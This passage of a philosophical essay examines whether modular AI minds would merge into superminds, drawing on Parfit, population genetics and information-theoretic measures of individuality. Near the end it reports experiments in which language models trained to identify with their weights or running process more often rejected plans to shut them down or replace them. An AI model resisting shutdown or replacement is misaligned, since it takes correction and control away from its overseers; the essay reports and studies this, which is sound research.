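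That may be too dismissive. Kahane's Identicals have full moral status even though nothing distinguishes them, and a submind that could suffer might have it too, even if something else controlled its goals. The Europa specialist could matter as an individual and still lack a freedom that most people would want.

Sovereignty can also protect a mind less than it seems to, because an agent that cannot alter the mind's goals may still be able to delete it and start a replacement with other goals. Shulman's superorganisms control their members' values in roughly this way, without editing anyone.

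### What could keep minds separate

To merge, minds have to translate between their formats and inspect each other for hidden faults. Afterwards they lose whatever benefit independence gave them, and this lost benefit is Millidge's internalisation gap. Suppose a merger would save two minds 10 units a year but use up 4 in extra coordination, and the gap were 7. The losses would total 11, so the minds would do better to stay apart. Better technology might reduce the extra coordination, but it would not necessarily reduce the gap.

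A coalition could also stop one mind from absorbing the rest, but it might have little time to act. Suppose one mind has 20 units of resources and the others have 80 between them. If the large mind doubles its resources every year while the others' stay the same, it matches their combined total after two years. Each smaller mind would also prefer to leave the resisting to the others, and the large mind could offer some of them a good price to join it.

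The coalition might even become the singleton it was meant to prevent. Shulman suggested that superorganisms that distrusted each other could enforce treaties with joint inspection teams. Each team would include copies from every member, and regular resets to a saved state would stop inspectors from passing on secrets. He thought such an arrangement could grow until it united the world in a singleton. The members might keep different values, but none could act freely against the others' wishes.

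#### Wanting to stay separate

Some minds might refuse to merge simply because they wanted to remain themselves. Millidge doubts this would last. Under strong selection, minds would become rare if independence put them at a disadvantage.

Technology might also let minds merge without giving up what they wanted. Suppose one mind wants to preserve forests and another wants to build telescopes. They could design a new mind that gives a fixed weight to each goal, check its code together, and then hand over their resources. If merging saved money, there could be more forests and more telescopes than before. But no merged mind could satisfy a mind that valued making its own decisions. Whether such minds survived would depend on how much slack they had.

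#### Rules against rewriting minds

Millidge suggests that AI developers could make respect for sovereignty a basic constraint on powerful systems. If a supermind could rearrange everyone's preferences, their agreement with its decisions would mean very little. He would allow exceptions for minds that attack others, much as courts can restrict the legal rights of people who commit crimes.

A rule like this has to bind whoever enforces it. If a supermind could repeal the rule, its subjects would not be sovereign. One possible solution is to require keys from three of five independent parties for any change to a mind, so that none of the five could make a change alone. This would work only while the five stayed independent, and a merger would end their independence.

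#### Distance

No signal can travel faster than light. The distance from the Earth to the Sun is one astronomical unit (AU), or about 150 million kilometres. Light covers 300,000 kilometres a second, so the trip takes about 500 seconds, or 8.3 minutes. The table also shows how long each delay would seem to minds that ran faster than a human brain.

| Distance | One-way delay | Delay for a mind 1,000 times faster | Delay for a mind a million times faster |
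|---|---|---|---|
| 1 AU | 8.3 minutes | 6 days | 16 years |
| 10 AU | 83 minutes | 58 days | 158 years |
| Nearest star | 4.2 years | 4,200 years | 4.2 million years |

A question and its answer take twice as long as a one-way message. Millidge thinks a supermind that could wait minutes or hours for its parts to agree might have a radius of 1 to 10 AU. Saturn orbits slightly less than 10 AU from the Sun. He does not expect distance to protect anyone in the solar system from such a mind. Human empires in the age of sail held together even though their orders took months to arrive.

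The comparison depends on how fast the minds think. For minds a thousand times faster than humans, a delay of 83 minutes would be like a two-month voyage. For minds a million times faster, it would seem longer than a human lifetime, and a distant part could change a great deal before the news reached the centre. Millidge allows for this by suggesting that a supermind might think on several scales, with quick decisions in each region and slower agreement between regions. Its outer parts would have some independence between messages.

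Even the nearest star is too far away for close control. The expansion of the universe will eventually separate some regions so that no signal from one can ever reach the other. A mind separated in this way from the supermind it came from would be completely independent of it.

#### How much contact keeps populations alike

Distance protects variety less, because a module that arrives years after it was sent can still be new to the minds that receive it. A settlement 4.2 light-years away could receive a module every day, each sent 4.2 years earlier.

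Population genetics suggests how much difference occasional contact can make. In 1931, the geneticist Sewall Wright modelled populations on separate islands that exchange a few migrants in each generation. Once the populations have settled down,

F_ST ≈ 1 / (4Nm + 1)

F_ST is the share of all genetic variation that lies between the islands. It is 0 if every island has the same mix of gene variants, and 1 if the islands differ but everyone on the same island has the same variant. N is the number of breeding individuals on each island, and m is the fraction who are new migrants each generation, so Nm is the number of new migrants per island per generation.

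| Migrants per generation | F_ST |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.02 |

One migrant per generation is enough to keep most of the variation within islands rather than between them, whether an island has a hundred inhabitants or a million. One migrant is a smaller share of a larger population, but the random changes that make islands differ are also slower there.

Wright's model fits minds only loosely. It assumes that the variants make no difference to survival, that migrants are a random sample, and that every island exchanges equally with the others. The 4 in the formula is for organisms that carry two copies of each gene, and it would be 2 for organisms with one copy. Minds would choose what to send and what to keep. If everyone in a settlement copied an excellent module on the day it arrived, one message could have a far larger effect than one migrant. But a settlement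 whose interfaces had changed might be unable to use the module, and one with unusual local conditions might not want it.

#### Values that never change

Distant minds might also stay aligned without any contact. Millidge points out that if a supermind could give its colonies perfectly stable values, they would keep pursuing its goals even after they became sovereign and it could no longer correct them. They would still act differently from one another, because their experiences would differ.

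Keeping a colony's values unchanged for millions of years requires extraordinary reliability. If the values had a one in a million chance of changing each year, they would have a 63 per cent chance of changing at least once in a million years. For a 99 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, the chance of change each year would have to be about one in 100 billion. With enough error checking, computers can copy a file of those values that accurately, but it is much harder to guarantee that a mind that keeps learning will go on understanding the file in the same way.

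### Whether merging would be bad

Danaher and Petersen think people should at least consider joining a hivemind. They imagine one that visits Earth and offers everyone a choice, whereas the Borg in *Star Trek*, the usual picture of a hivemind, absorb their victims by force. In a broad sense, they say, people already belong to hiveminds, since couples and companies can act as agents. They defend the extreme case, in which members dissolve into the collective and nobody can recover them as separate agents.

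They first argue for openness, because moral views have changed enormously. In the late 1700s, many Europeans accepted slavery and thought women should not have the same legal rights as men. So people today should expect some of their own views to be wrong, perhaps including the view that individuals matter most. Ancient Greek societies gave more importance to family and state, and many Buddhists deny that there is a lasting self.

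This gives some reason to listen but not much reason to join. The end of slavery and the growth of women's rights gave individuals more protection against the groups that controlled them, so someone could conclude from the same history that individuals are still valued too little.

The second argument is that a hivemind would provide things people already value. Friends and lovers want to be close, and joined minds could be closer than any couple. Many problems are too large for one person, and a group that shared its beliefs and intentions might solve more of them. People tend to favour themselves, and members of one mind would have no separate selves to favour. Finally, many people find meaning in belonging to something larger, and a collective could outlive all its original members.

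A complete merger may not be the best way to achieve intimacy, solve problems or reduce selfishness. Danaher and Petersen acknowledge that intimacy may require two people, but reply that people who seek it are usually trying to remove the barriers between them. Large teams already solve problems while their members remain separate individuals. A hivemind would remove selfishness only among its own members, and it might treat outsiders as badly as a selfish person does.

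#### Objections and replies

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that people must think of themselves as unified agents because each has one body, and a body with conflicting motives still has to do one thing at a time. Tim Christie similarly held that human morality rests on the fact that people are physically separate organisms. Danaher and Petersen reply that Korsgaard and Christie both allow that technology could change this. They also mention Galen Strawson, who says he experiences his life as a series of short-lived selves and has no strong sense of being one person over time.

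Another objection is that attempts to put the group above the individual have gone very badly, as under communist regimes. Danaher and Petersen answer that those regimes forced people to take part and were not trying to create a single mind. For a merger of minds, they would require consent, at least until the merger was well advanced.

But can anyone consent to stop being a separate person? Danaher and Petersen think the closest comparison is with assisted dying, since a person who dissolves into a hivemind would no longer exist as a self. If someone can reasonably choose death to end great suffering, they argue, someone can also choose to merge for a great enough good. They advise people to try milder connections before taking a step that they could not reverse. Danaher returned to the subject in a published debate with the philosopher Sven Nyholm, Danaher and Nyholm (2021), *Should We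 Use Technology to Merge Minds?*

Zohny and Savulescu are more cautious. They warn that if two people choose to link their brains, one may come to dominate the other, or both may lose all privacy of thought. They also think a sudden and complete merger could be a kind of death for both people, with a new person in their place, while a gradual one might let each of them continue. But domination could be hard to notice in a gradual merger, because the weaker partner's wishes might change too. Someone who had slowly taken on a partner's opinions might sincerely say she was happy with the arrangement.

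Competition could also make the choice to merge less free. If merged minds did the same work for less money, an upload that refused a collective's invitation might soon be unable to pay for its computer. Its consent would mean more if something like Bostrom's tax let it afford to refuse.

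## What makes a mind distinct, and whether it lasts as modules are replaced

Minds that all came to contain the same modules would lose their individuality only if individuality lies in those modules, as the argument's fifth premise claims. The premise could be true of what sets a mind apart from others but false of what makes it last.

### Information that comes from within

In his September 2026 essay, Millidge proposes that a thing's individuality is the information in it that nobody could work out from its environment, function and the selection pressure on it. He adds that, for a mind, this information must also last and help predict what the mind will do.

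A bit is the amount of information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. If a mind has ten slots for modules and five equally likely variants for each, specifying its modules takes log₂(5¹⁰), or about 23 bits. If competition allows only one variant in seven of the slots, an outsider can fill those in without examining the mind, and about 7 bits remain. If competition allows only one variant in all ten, the modules contribute nothing to the mind's individuality.

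Millidge applies the idea to a routine that multiplies matrices, which are tables of numbers. The routine has to run extremely fast on particular hardware, which largely dictates the method, but the programmer can still choose the matrices' names and write almost anything in the comments. Millidge counts these choices as a limited kind of individuality. But they don't affect what the routine computes, so similar details in a mind would not meet his condition about predicting behaviour.

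He also contrasts the theory of relativity with a Dolly Parton song. If Einstein had not discovered relativity, Millidge thinks, somebody would have found basically the same theory within a decade or two. Later physicists have reworked it, so the version students learn contains little of Einstein except his name and perhaps some notation. But a vast number of possible songs would please listeners, and nobody else was likely to write exactly this one. Similarly, minds that developed their physics modules separately would probably end up with much the same one, while their tastes in jokes would be more likely to differ.

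Unpredictable information doesn't always count as individuality. Suppose an upload carries a file of terabytes of random bits. Nobody could guess the bits, and they may last for centuries, but Millidge excludes them because they don't affect what the upload does. He admits that random noise is harder to exclude when a supermind adds it to a submind's policy. This noise lasts and slightly changes the submind's behaviour, so it meets all his conditions, yet he doesn't want to count it. He thinks a better definition would need an account of meaningful information. But that account couldn't rule out noise just because it arose by chance, since chance events in the womb may have produced some of the traits that people value in each other.

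Anyone who has an upload can predict everything about a fresh copy of it, and Millidge doubts that the copy is an individual until it has had experiences of its own. But anyone who has the copy can predict everything about the original just as well. If the "environment" includes other minds, copying an upload would take away the original's individuality without changing anything about the original. If it doesn't, the copy has as much individuality as the original.

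Drawing the line to include other minds measures how distinct a mind is. Leaving them out measures how much of the mind is due to chance and history, including accidents that a whole population may share. In the earlier example of two competing standards, A has about a 40 per cent chance of winning, so an outsider needs almost one bit of information to learn which standard won. If A wins and every mind adopts it, they all contain that bit, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

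### How well a system predicts itself

In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) tried to identify biological individuals and measure their individuality without relying on visible boundaries such as cell membranes, so that an ant colony or a virus could qualify. They define an individual as a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future, and allow individuality to come in degrees.

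Let S be the state of the system, E the state of its environment, n the present and n + 1 the next moment. I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, and a vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". The three measures are

organismal individuality = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ)

colonial individuality = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ)

environmental determination = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ)

A mind with one switch shows how they differ. The switch is equally likely to start on or off, and the environment also has two equally likely states.

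| What the mind does with its switch | Environment | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | Changes at random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Copies the environment | Changes at random | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Copies the environment | Never changes | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Flips it when the environment is on | Changes at random | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The colonial measure is the closest to Millidge's proposal because it leaves out whatever the environment explains. The third row resembles a mind that always adopts the modules the market rewards. If the market never changes, the mind's future can be predicted perfectly from its own past, but it can be predicted just as well from the market.

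Both measures of individuality are taken on one system over time, without comparing it with others, so neither would tell two identical minds apart. They are closer to measures of persistence than of distinctiveness. A random file that never changes also scores high on both, which is why Millidge needs his condition about behaviour.

It is also hard to tell from either measure where one individual ends and another begins. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways. Ten modules, treated as one variable each, can be divided in 1,022 ways. Adding a part to the system can raise its organismal or colonial score but never lower it, so a supermind would score at least as high as any of its subminds. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that finding exact boundaries would require a penalty for size.

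### Types, tokens and language models

The three *a*'s in "banana" are three tokens of one type of letter. In Millidge's terms, a policy is a type of mind and each running copy of it is a token. Two conversations with a language model whose weights don't change are different tokens of one type. Further training gradually turns the model into another type, and a mind that kept learning as it ran would change its own type.

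It is less obvious what counts as one token. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider whether the mind, if there is one, is the model, the hardware or the conversation. The hardware is a poor candidate, because a company may process successive messages in one conversation in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may work on many conversations at once. They prefer the "virtual instance", which is the model as it takes part in one conversation, wherever it runs. They also take seriously the idea that the individual is a persona, the character a model adopts.

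The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that little besides the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also stores internal results from each earlier token (a word or part of a word) and draws on them later. They count 64,000 such connections in Llama 3 70B after 100 tokens. However, another copy of the model could recompute those results from the transcript. Whether the stored results help make the conversation one lasting mind therefore depends on whether the causal route by which information reaches later steps matters, or only the information itself.

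Douglas and colleagues' 2026 paper *The Artificial Self* argues that an AI could coherently regard several of these things as itself. An AI that identifies with its weights might see their replacement as death, whereas one that identifies with its whole family of models might see the same change as growing older. In their experiments, telling an AI to adopt a different identity could change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals.

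Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested this by training separate versions of five models to describe themselves as their weights, their running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that contained no wishes or value judgements. They then described a plan to end one of these five things while leaving the others alone, and asked whether the model approved.

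Every version became more likely to reject the plan that would end whatever it had been trained to identify as itself. The average increase ranged from 8 percentage points for versions trained to identify with their goals to 52 for those trained to identify with the running process. Resistance to the other plans mostly fell or changed little, so the training didn't just make the models resist every plan more. These were choices in written scenarios, and they don't show that a model is its weights or its goals. But they suggest that a developer can change what a mind regards as itself with a little training, and could give many minds the same idea of what they are.

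### Parfit on survival

Philosophers distinguish qualitative identity, which means being exactly alike, from numerical identity, which means being the same individual. Persistence is about numerical identity. In *The unimportance of identity*, Parfit gives the example of two white billiard balls, which may be qualitatively identical but are not numerically identical, because there are two of them. If someone paints one red, it no longer looks as it did yesterday, but it is still the same ball.

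In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit counts two stages of a life as strongly connected if there are at least half as many direct psychological links between them as there are from one day to the next in almost any ordinary life. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. A woman of 80 may remember nothing from when she was five, but she is continuous with that child if each day of her life was strongly connected to the one before.

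Parfit then imagined a range of operations, which he called the Combined Spectrum. At one end, scientists replace a few of his cells with cells modelled on those of Greta Garbo at the age of 30. Further along, they replace more cells, and the resulting person is more like her in body and mind. At the far end, they destroy him and build a perfect replica of Garbo. Parfit thought that he would survive the smallest operations but not the largest, and that in many cases between them it would be neither true nor false that the resulting person was him.

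This differs from the Physical Spectrum, in which, as Parfit (1987) explained, exact duplicates replace his cells and the resulting person is always just like him. The Combined Spectrum casts doubt on a conclusion that the course notes *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023) present as tempting, that someone who could survive one tiny replacement could survive them all. The same reasoning would imply that Parfit could survive as a replica of Garbo.

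### A mind that replaces one module a year

Suppose a mind has ten modules, each on its own chip in one cabinet. Once a year, it replaces one module and its chip with a different module from another mind. To keep the example simple, each module holds a tenth of the mind's memories, intentions, beliefs and traits, and the new module receives nothing from the old one.

| | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
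| Original modules and chips left | 5 of 10 | None |
| Original pairs of modules left | 10 of 45 | None |
| Chain of strong psychological connections | Unbroken | Unbroken |
| Psychological continuity view | Same mind | Same mind |
| Physical view that requires original parts | No clear answer | Different mind |
| Physical view that allows gradual replacement | Same mind | Same mind |
| What matters, according to Parfit | Half the direct links and the chain | Only the chain |

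On the continuity view, the mind survives even though none of its first-year modules are left in the tenth year. Each replacement leaves nine-tenths of the mind in place, well above Parfit's threshold of half. But if a mind's character depends on how its modules work together, it changes faster than the number of surviving modules suggests. At year five, half the original modules remain, but only 22 per cent of the original pairs are intact.

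The speed of replacement also matters. If the mind replaced all ten modules at once, it would be at the far end of something like the Combined Spectrum, and on the continuity view it would not survive. Replacing six at once would also break the chain, because only 40 per cent of the links would remain. Replacing one module a second would keep nine-tenths of the modules in place at every step, but the new modules would have no time to learn anything from the old ones, so it is hard to believe that this ten-second chain would preserve the original mind.

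People's bodies replace much of their matter over a lifetime, so someone who takes the physical view, that a person lasts as long as her body does, will probably allow gradual change. But this view gives strange results for software. If all ten modules ran on one computer that never changed, the physical basis would be the same at year ten even though the whole mind was different. If the program moved to another data centre every night, it might be a new mind each morning. According to *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, Parfit thought physical relations mattered only because mental events need some physical medium. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly proposes a version of psychological continuity for digital agents.

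Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, suggests a test that neither view includes. For a later thing to continue an earlier one, each step between them must be small, and changing the earlier thing must also change the later one. If the ten-module mind always installs the standard best module, it will be the same at year ten whatever it was like at the start, so it fails the test despite its small steps. It could pass if its old modules trained the new ones or influenced which ones it chose. The proposal deserves caution because it is a preprint largely written by an AI model, and its mathematics concerns simple grid-based programs, not minds. But the test does identify a weakness in relying on small steps alone.

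### Division and fusion

Suppose a warehouse keeps the ten discarded modules and chips, and somebody reassembles them in year ten. The mind in the cabinet has an unbroken history, while the mind from the warehouse has all the original parts. This is the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, in which the owners replace a ship's planks one by one and someone builds a second ship from the old planks. Doubrovinski treats the case as one ship that has split into two, with no further answer about which is the original.

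Parfit came to a similar view by imagining that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body. Both of the people who wake up have his memories and character. They can't both be him, because they are two people and he is one. Yet if only one transplant had worked, he would have survived, and it would be odd if he died because both worked. He concluded that his relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even though it isn't identity. He held that psychological connectedness and continuity are what matter, whatever their cause.

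The Branch-Line Case makes the same point about copies. A machine scans Parfit and builds a replica on Mars but leaves him alive on Earth, where he will soon die. The replica isn't him, since both are alive at once. But Parfit thinks having such a replica is about as good as ordinary survival. If he is right, a mind facing deletion should care a great deal whether a recent copy will continue, and very little whether that copy will be the same mind.

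Parfit also considered fusion, in which two people become one who seems to remember both lives. He thought fusion could preserve part of what matters, and more of it if the two were alike. If two modular minds share no modules and merge by taking five from each, each keeps half of itself. If they already share eight of their ten modules, the merged mind can include those eight plus one more from each, so each keeps nine of its ten. By this measure, minds that had become alike would lose less by merging.

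### An objection from ordinary life

Parfit's conclusion depends heavily on imaginary cases. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Never forget where you came from*, ask why a theory of what people should care about has to cover such cases. Personal identity might be a biological fact that is reliable in every situation people really face, and that might be enough to justify caring about one's own future. If no machine could ever copy a living creature exactly, intuitions about replicas could mislead people about creatures like themselves.

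This is a serious objection for humans. Modular minds would have more trouble using it, because replacement, copying and merging would be ordinary events in their lives. They might still need identity for practical reasons. Moore and Gottlieb quote the philosopher Elijah Millgram as saying that anyone who tries to build selves soon has to include some of the main features of personal identity over time.

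A mind that borrows money and replaces all its modules before the loan is due might claim that the borrower no longer exists. If courts accepted this, nobody would lend to minds that changed their modules. The minds would probably agree on a rule, such as that whichever mind has the borrower's controller owes the debt. Such a rule could make identity important in everyday life even if Parfit is right that it has no importance of its own. It would also give minds that want credit a reason to remain recognisable over time.

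### Standard skills and a personal core

Someone can accept that all minds will use the same skill modules and still reject the fifth premise. A mind might rent the same planner and language module as everyone else but keep its own memories, commitments and controller, much as two novelists can use the same word processor and write different novels. Millidge similarly suggests that a mind that constantly swaps modules could still be an individual because of which modules it loads and which skills it learns for itself, as long as these choices form a lasting pattern.

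In the ten-module example, the mind could replace its seven skill modules over seven years and leave the other three alone. At year ten, it would still remember its past, keep its promises and make decisions in its usual way. Most people would probably call it the same mind even if they gave little weight to the unbroken chain.

But a memory and a controller also do jobs, and someone may be able to copy or replace them. If so, they are modules too, and this reply succeeds only if something stops minds from sharing them.

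#### Controllers

A mind whose controller picks better modules has an advantage, so competition would favour good controllers just as it favours good planners. If every mind rented the same executive module, as Bostrom's uploads might, minds would no longer differ in their style of decision-making.

A standard controller might still work with different goals, just as two companies can use the same accounting software and spend their money on different things. Under Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, competitors can copy each other's methods without copying their aims. But some goals help a mind compete more than others. A mind that wants to build observatories for their own sake will have fewer resources left for competing than one that wants only to make more copies of itself.

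Controllers could also keep different habits where several modules are equally good. Suppose two planners suit a task equally well, and minds overall choose each one half the time. An unknown mind's choice then has one bit of uncertainty. If a particular mind picks the same planner 90 per cent of the time, knowing which mind is choosing reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits. That habit is a small part of the mind's individuality in Millidge's sense. If one planner is clearly better, every good controller will choose it, and knowing which mind is choosing won't help predict the choice.

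#### Memories

Memories may be easier to share than character. Sotala and Valpola describe a mind that receives another's memories but keeps its own way of thinking, and they expect some people to offer parts of their knowledge for anyone to copy. If 1,000 minds pooled equal numbers of memories and each kept everything, only one in a thousand of a mind's memories would come from its own life. The mind could label its own memories, but if it lost the labels, it might be unable to tell its past from the others'.

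Minds would have little commercial reason to copy memories that are useless to them. A surgeon's memory of a difficult operation could help other surgeons, but her memory of a childhood holiday probably wouldn't. The memories most particular to one life might therefore be the least likely to spread. A mind with very few spare resources would also delete them first to save storage.

Keeping its memories may not be enough for a mind to last if its controller changes. Birch compares successive steps of an AI conversation to a doctor handing over to a colleague who reads the patient's notes. The notes don't make the second doctor a continuation of the first. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) replies that a transcript can do more for an AI character than notes do for a doctor, because another copy of the same model can carry on as the first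 would have. It allows that Birch may be right when a different model takes over. If a modular mind kept its memories but replaced its controller, the new controller could be in the second doctor's position.

#### Different histories

Two minds that share a controller are still different tokens if they have different experiences, but they may soon behave alike, especially if both learn well about the same world.

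Suppose one mind has seen a coin land heads in seven of ten tosses, and another has seen the same coin land heads in three of ten. Their estimates of how often it lands heads are 70 and 30 per cent. Each then watches 10,000 more tosses, half of them heads. If they count all the tosses they have seen, their estimates become 50.02 and 49.98 per cent. Their histories still differ, but they now agree almost exactly about the coin.

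Beliefs about physics or medicine would tend to converge like this, but commitments need not. If one mind has promised to look after Ann and another has promised to look after Ben, more evidence about the world gives neither a reason to switch. These differences could last as long as the minds keep their promises, and minds that rely on trust have a practical reason to keep them. But different commitments don't have to make minds very different in character, just as two nurses can be equally devoted to different patients.

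*Community First Theory* provides a little evidence, from the single-celled organism *Tetrahymena*, about how individuality can develop in a group with a common origin. Shortly after division, 97 per cent of the cells were strongly coupled to their siblings, so a cell's own past added little information beyond what its siblings provided. Once a group had eight cells, the futures of 27 per cent of the cells depended almost entirely on their own pasts. Some of the coupling then returned before the next division. Separate histories may therefore produce independence without making it permanent, though single cells are very different from minds that exchange memories.

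### Ceasing to exist and becoming like everyone else

Suppose mind A replaces its skills one by one until they match everyone else's, but keeps its memories, promises and controller. A has become less unusual, but it has probably survived. If mind B lets a supplier replace everything in it overnight, B has probably ceased to exist, even if the new modules are rare.

If A then adopts the standard controller and pools all its memories, the difference between the two losses becomes harder to see, because many other minds could then do, say and remember almost exactly what A can. On Parfit's theory, deleting A could still matter even though so many similar minds would remain, because similarity isn't enough for psychological continuity. A mind that copied its memories and character from A is related to A much as Parfit's replica is related to him, while a stranger that bought the same modules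 from the same supplier resembles A without continuing A's life.

Minds themselves might ignore this distinction. Hao and Ho asked their models about a plan to shut them down and give their work to another system. The untrained models approved 47 per cent of the time when the substitute was identical to them and 58 per cent when it was unrelated. Models trained to identify with their weights approved 74 per cent of the time when the substitute was identical and 18 per cent when it was unrelated. If modular minds learned to regard any system with the same modules as being themselves, becoming more alike could make them much more willing to be deleted, whether or not another mind would actually continue their lives.
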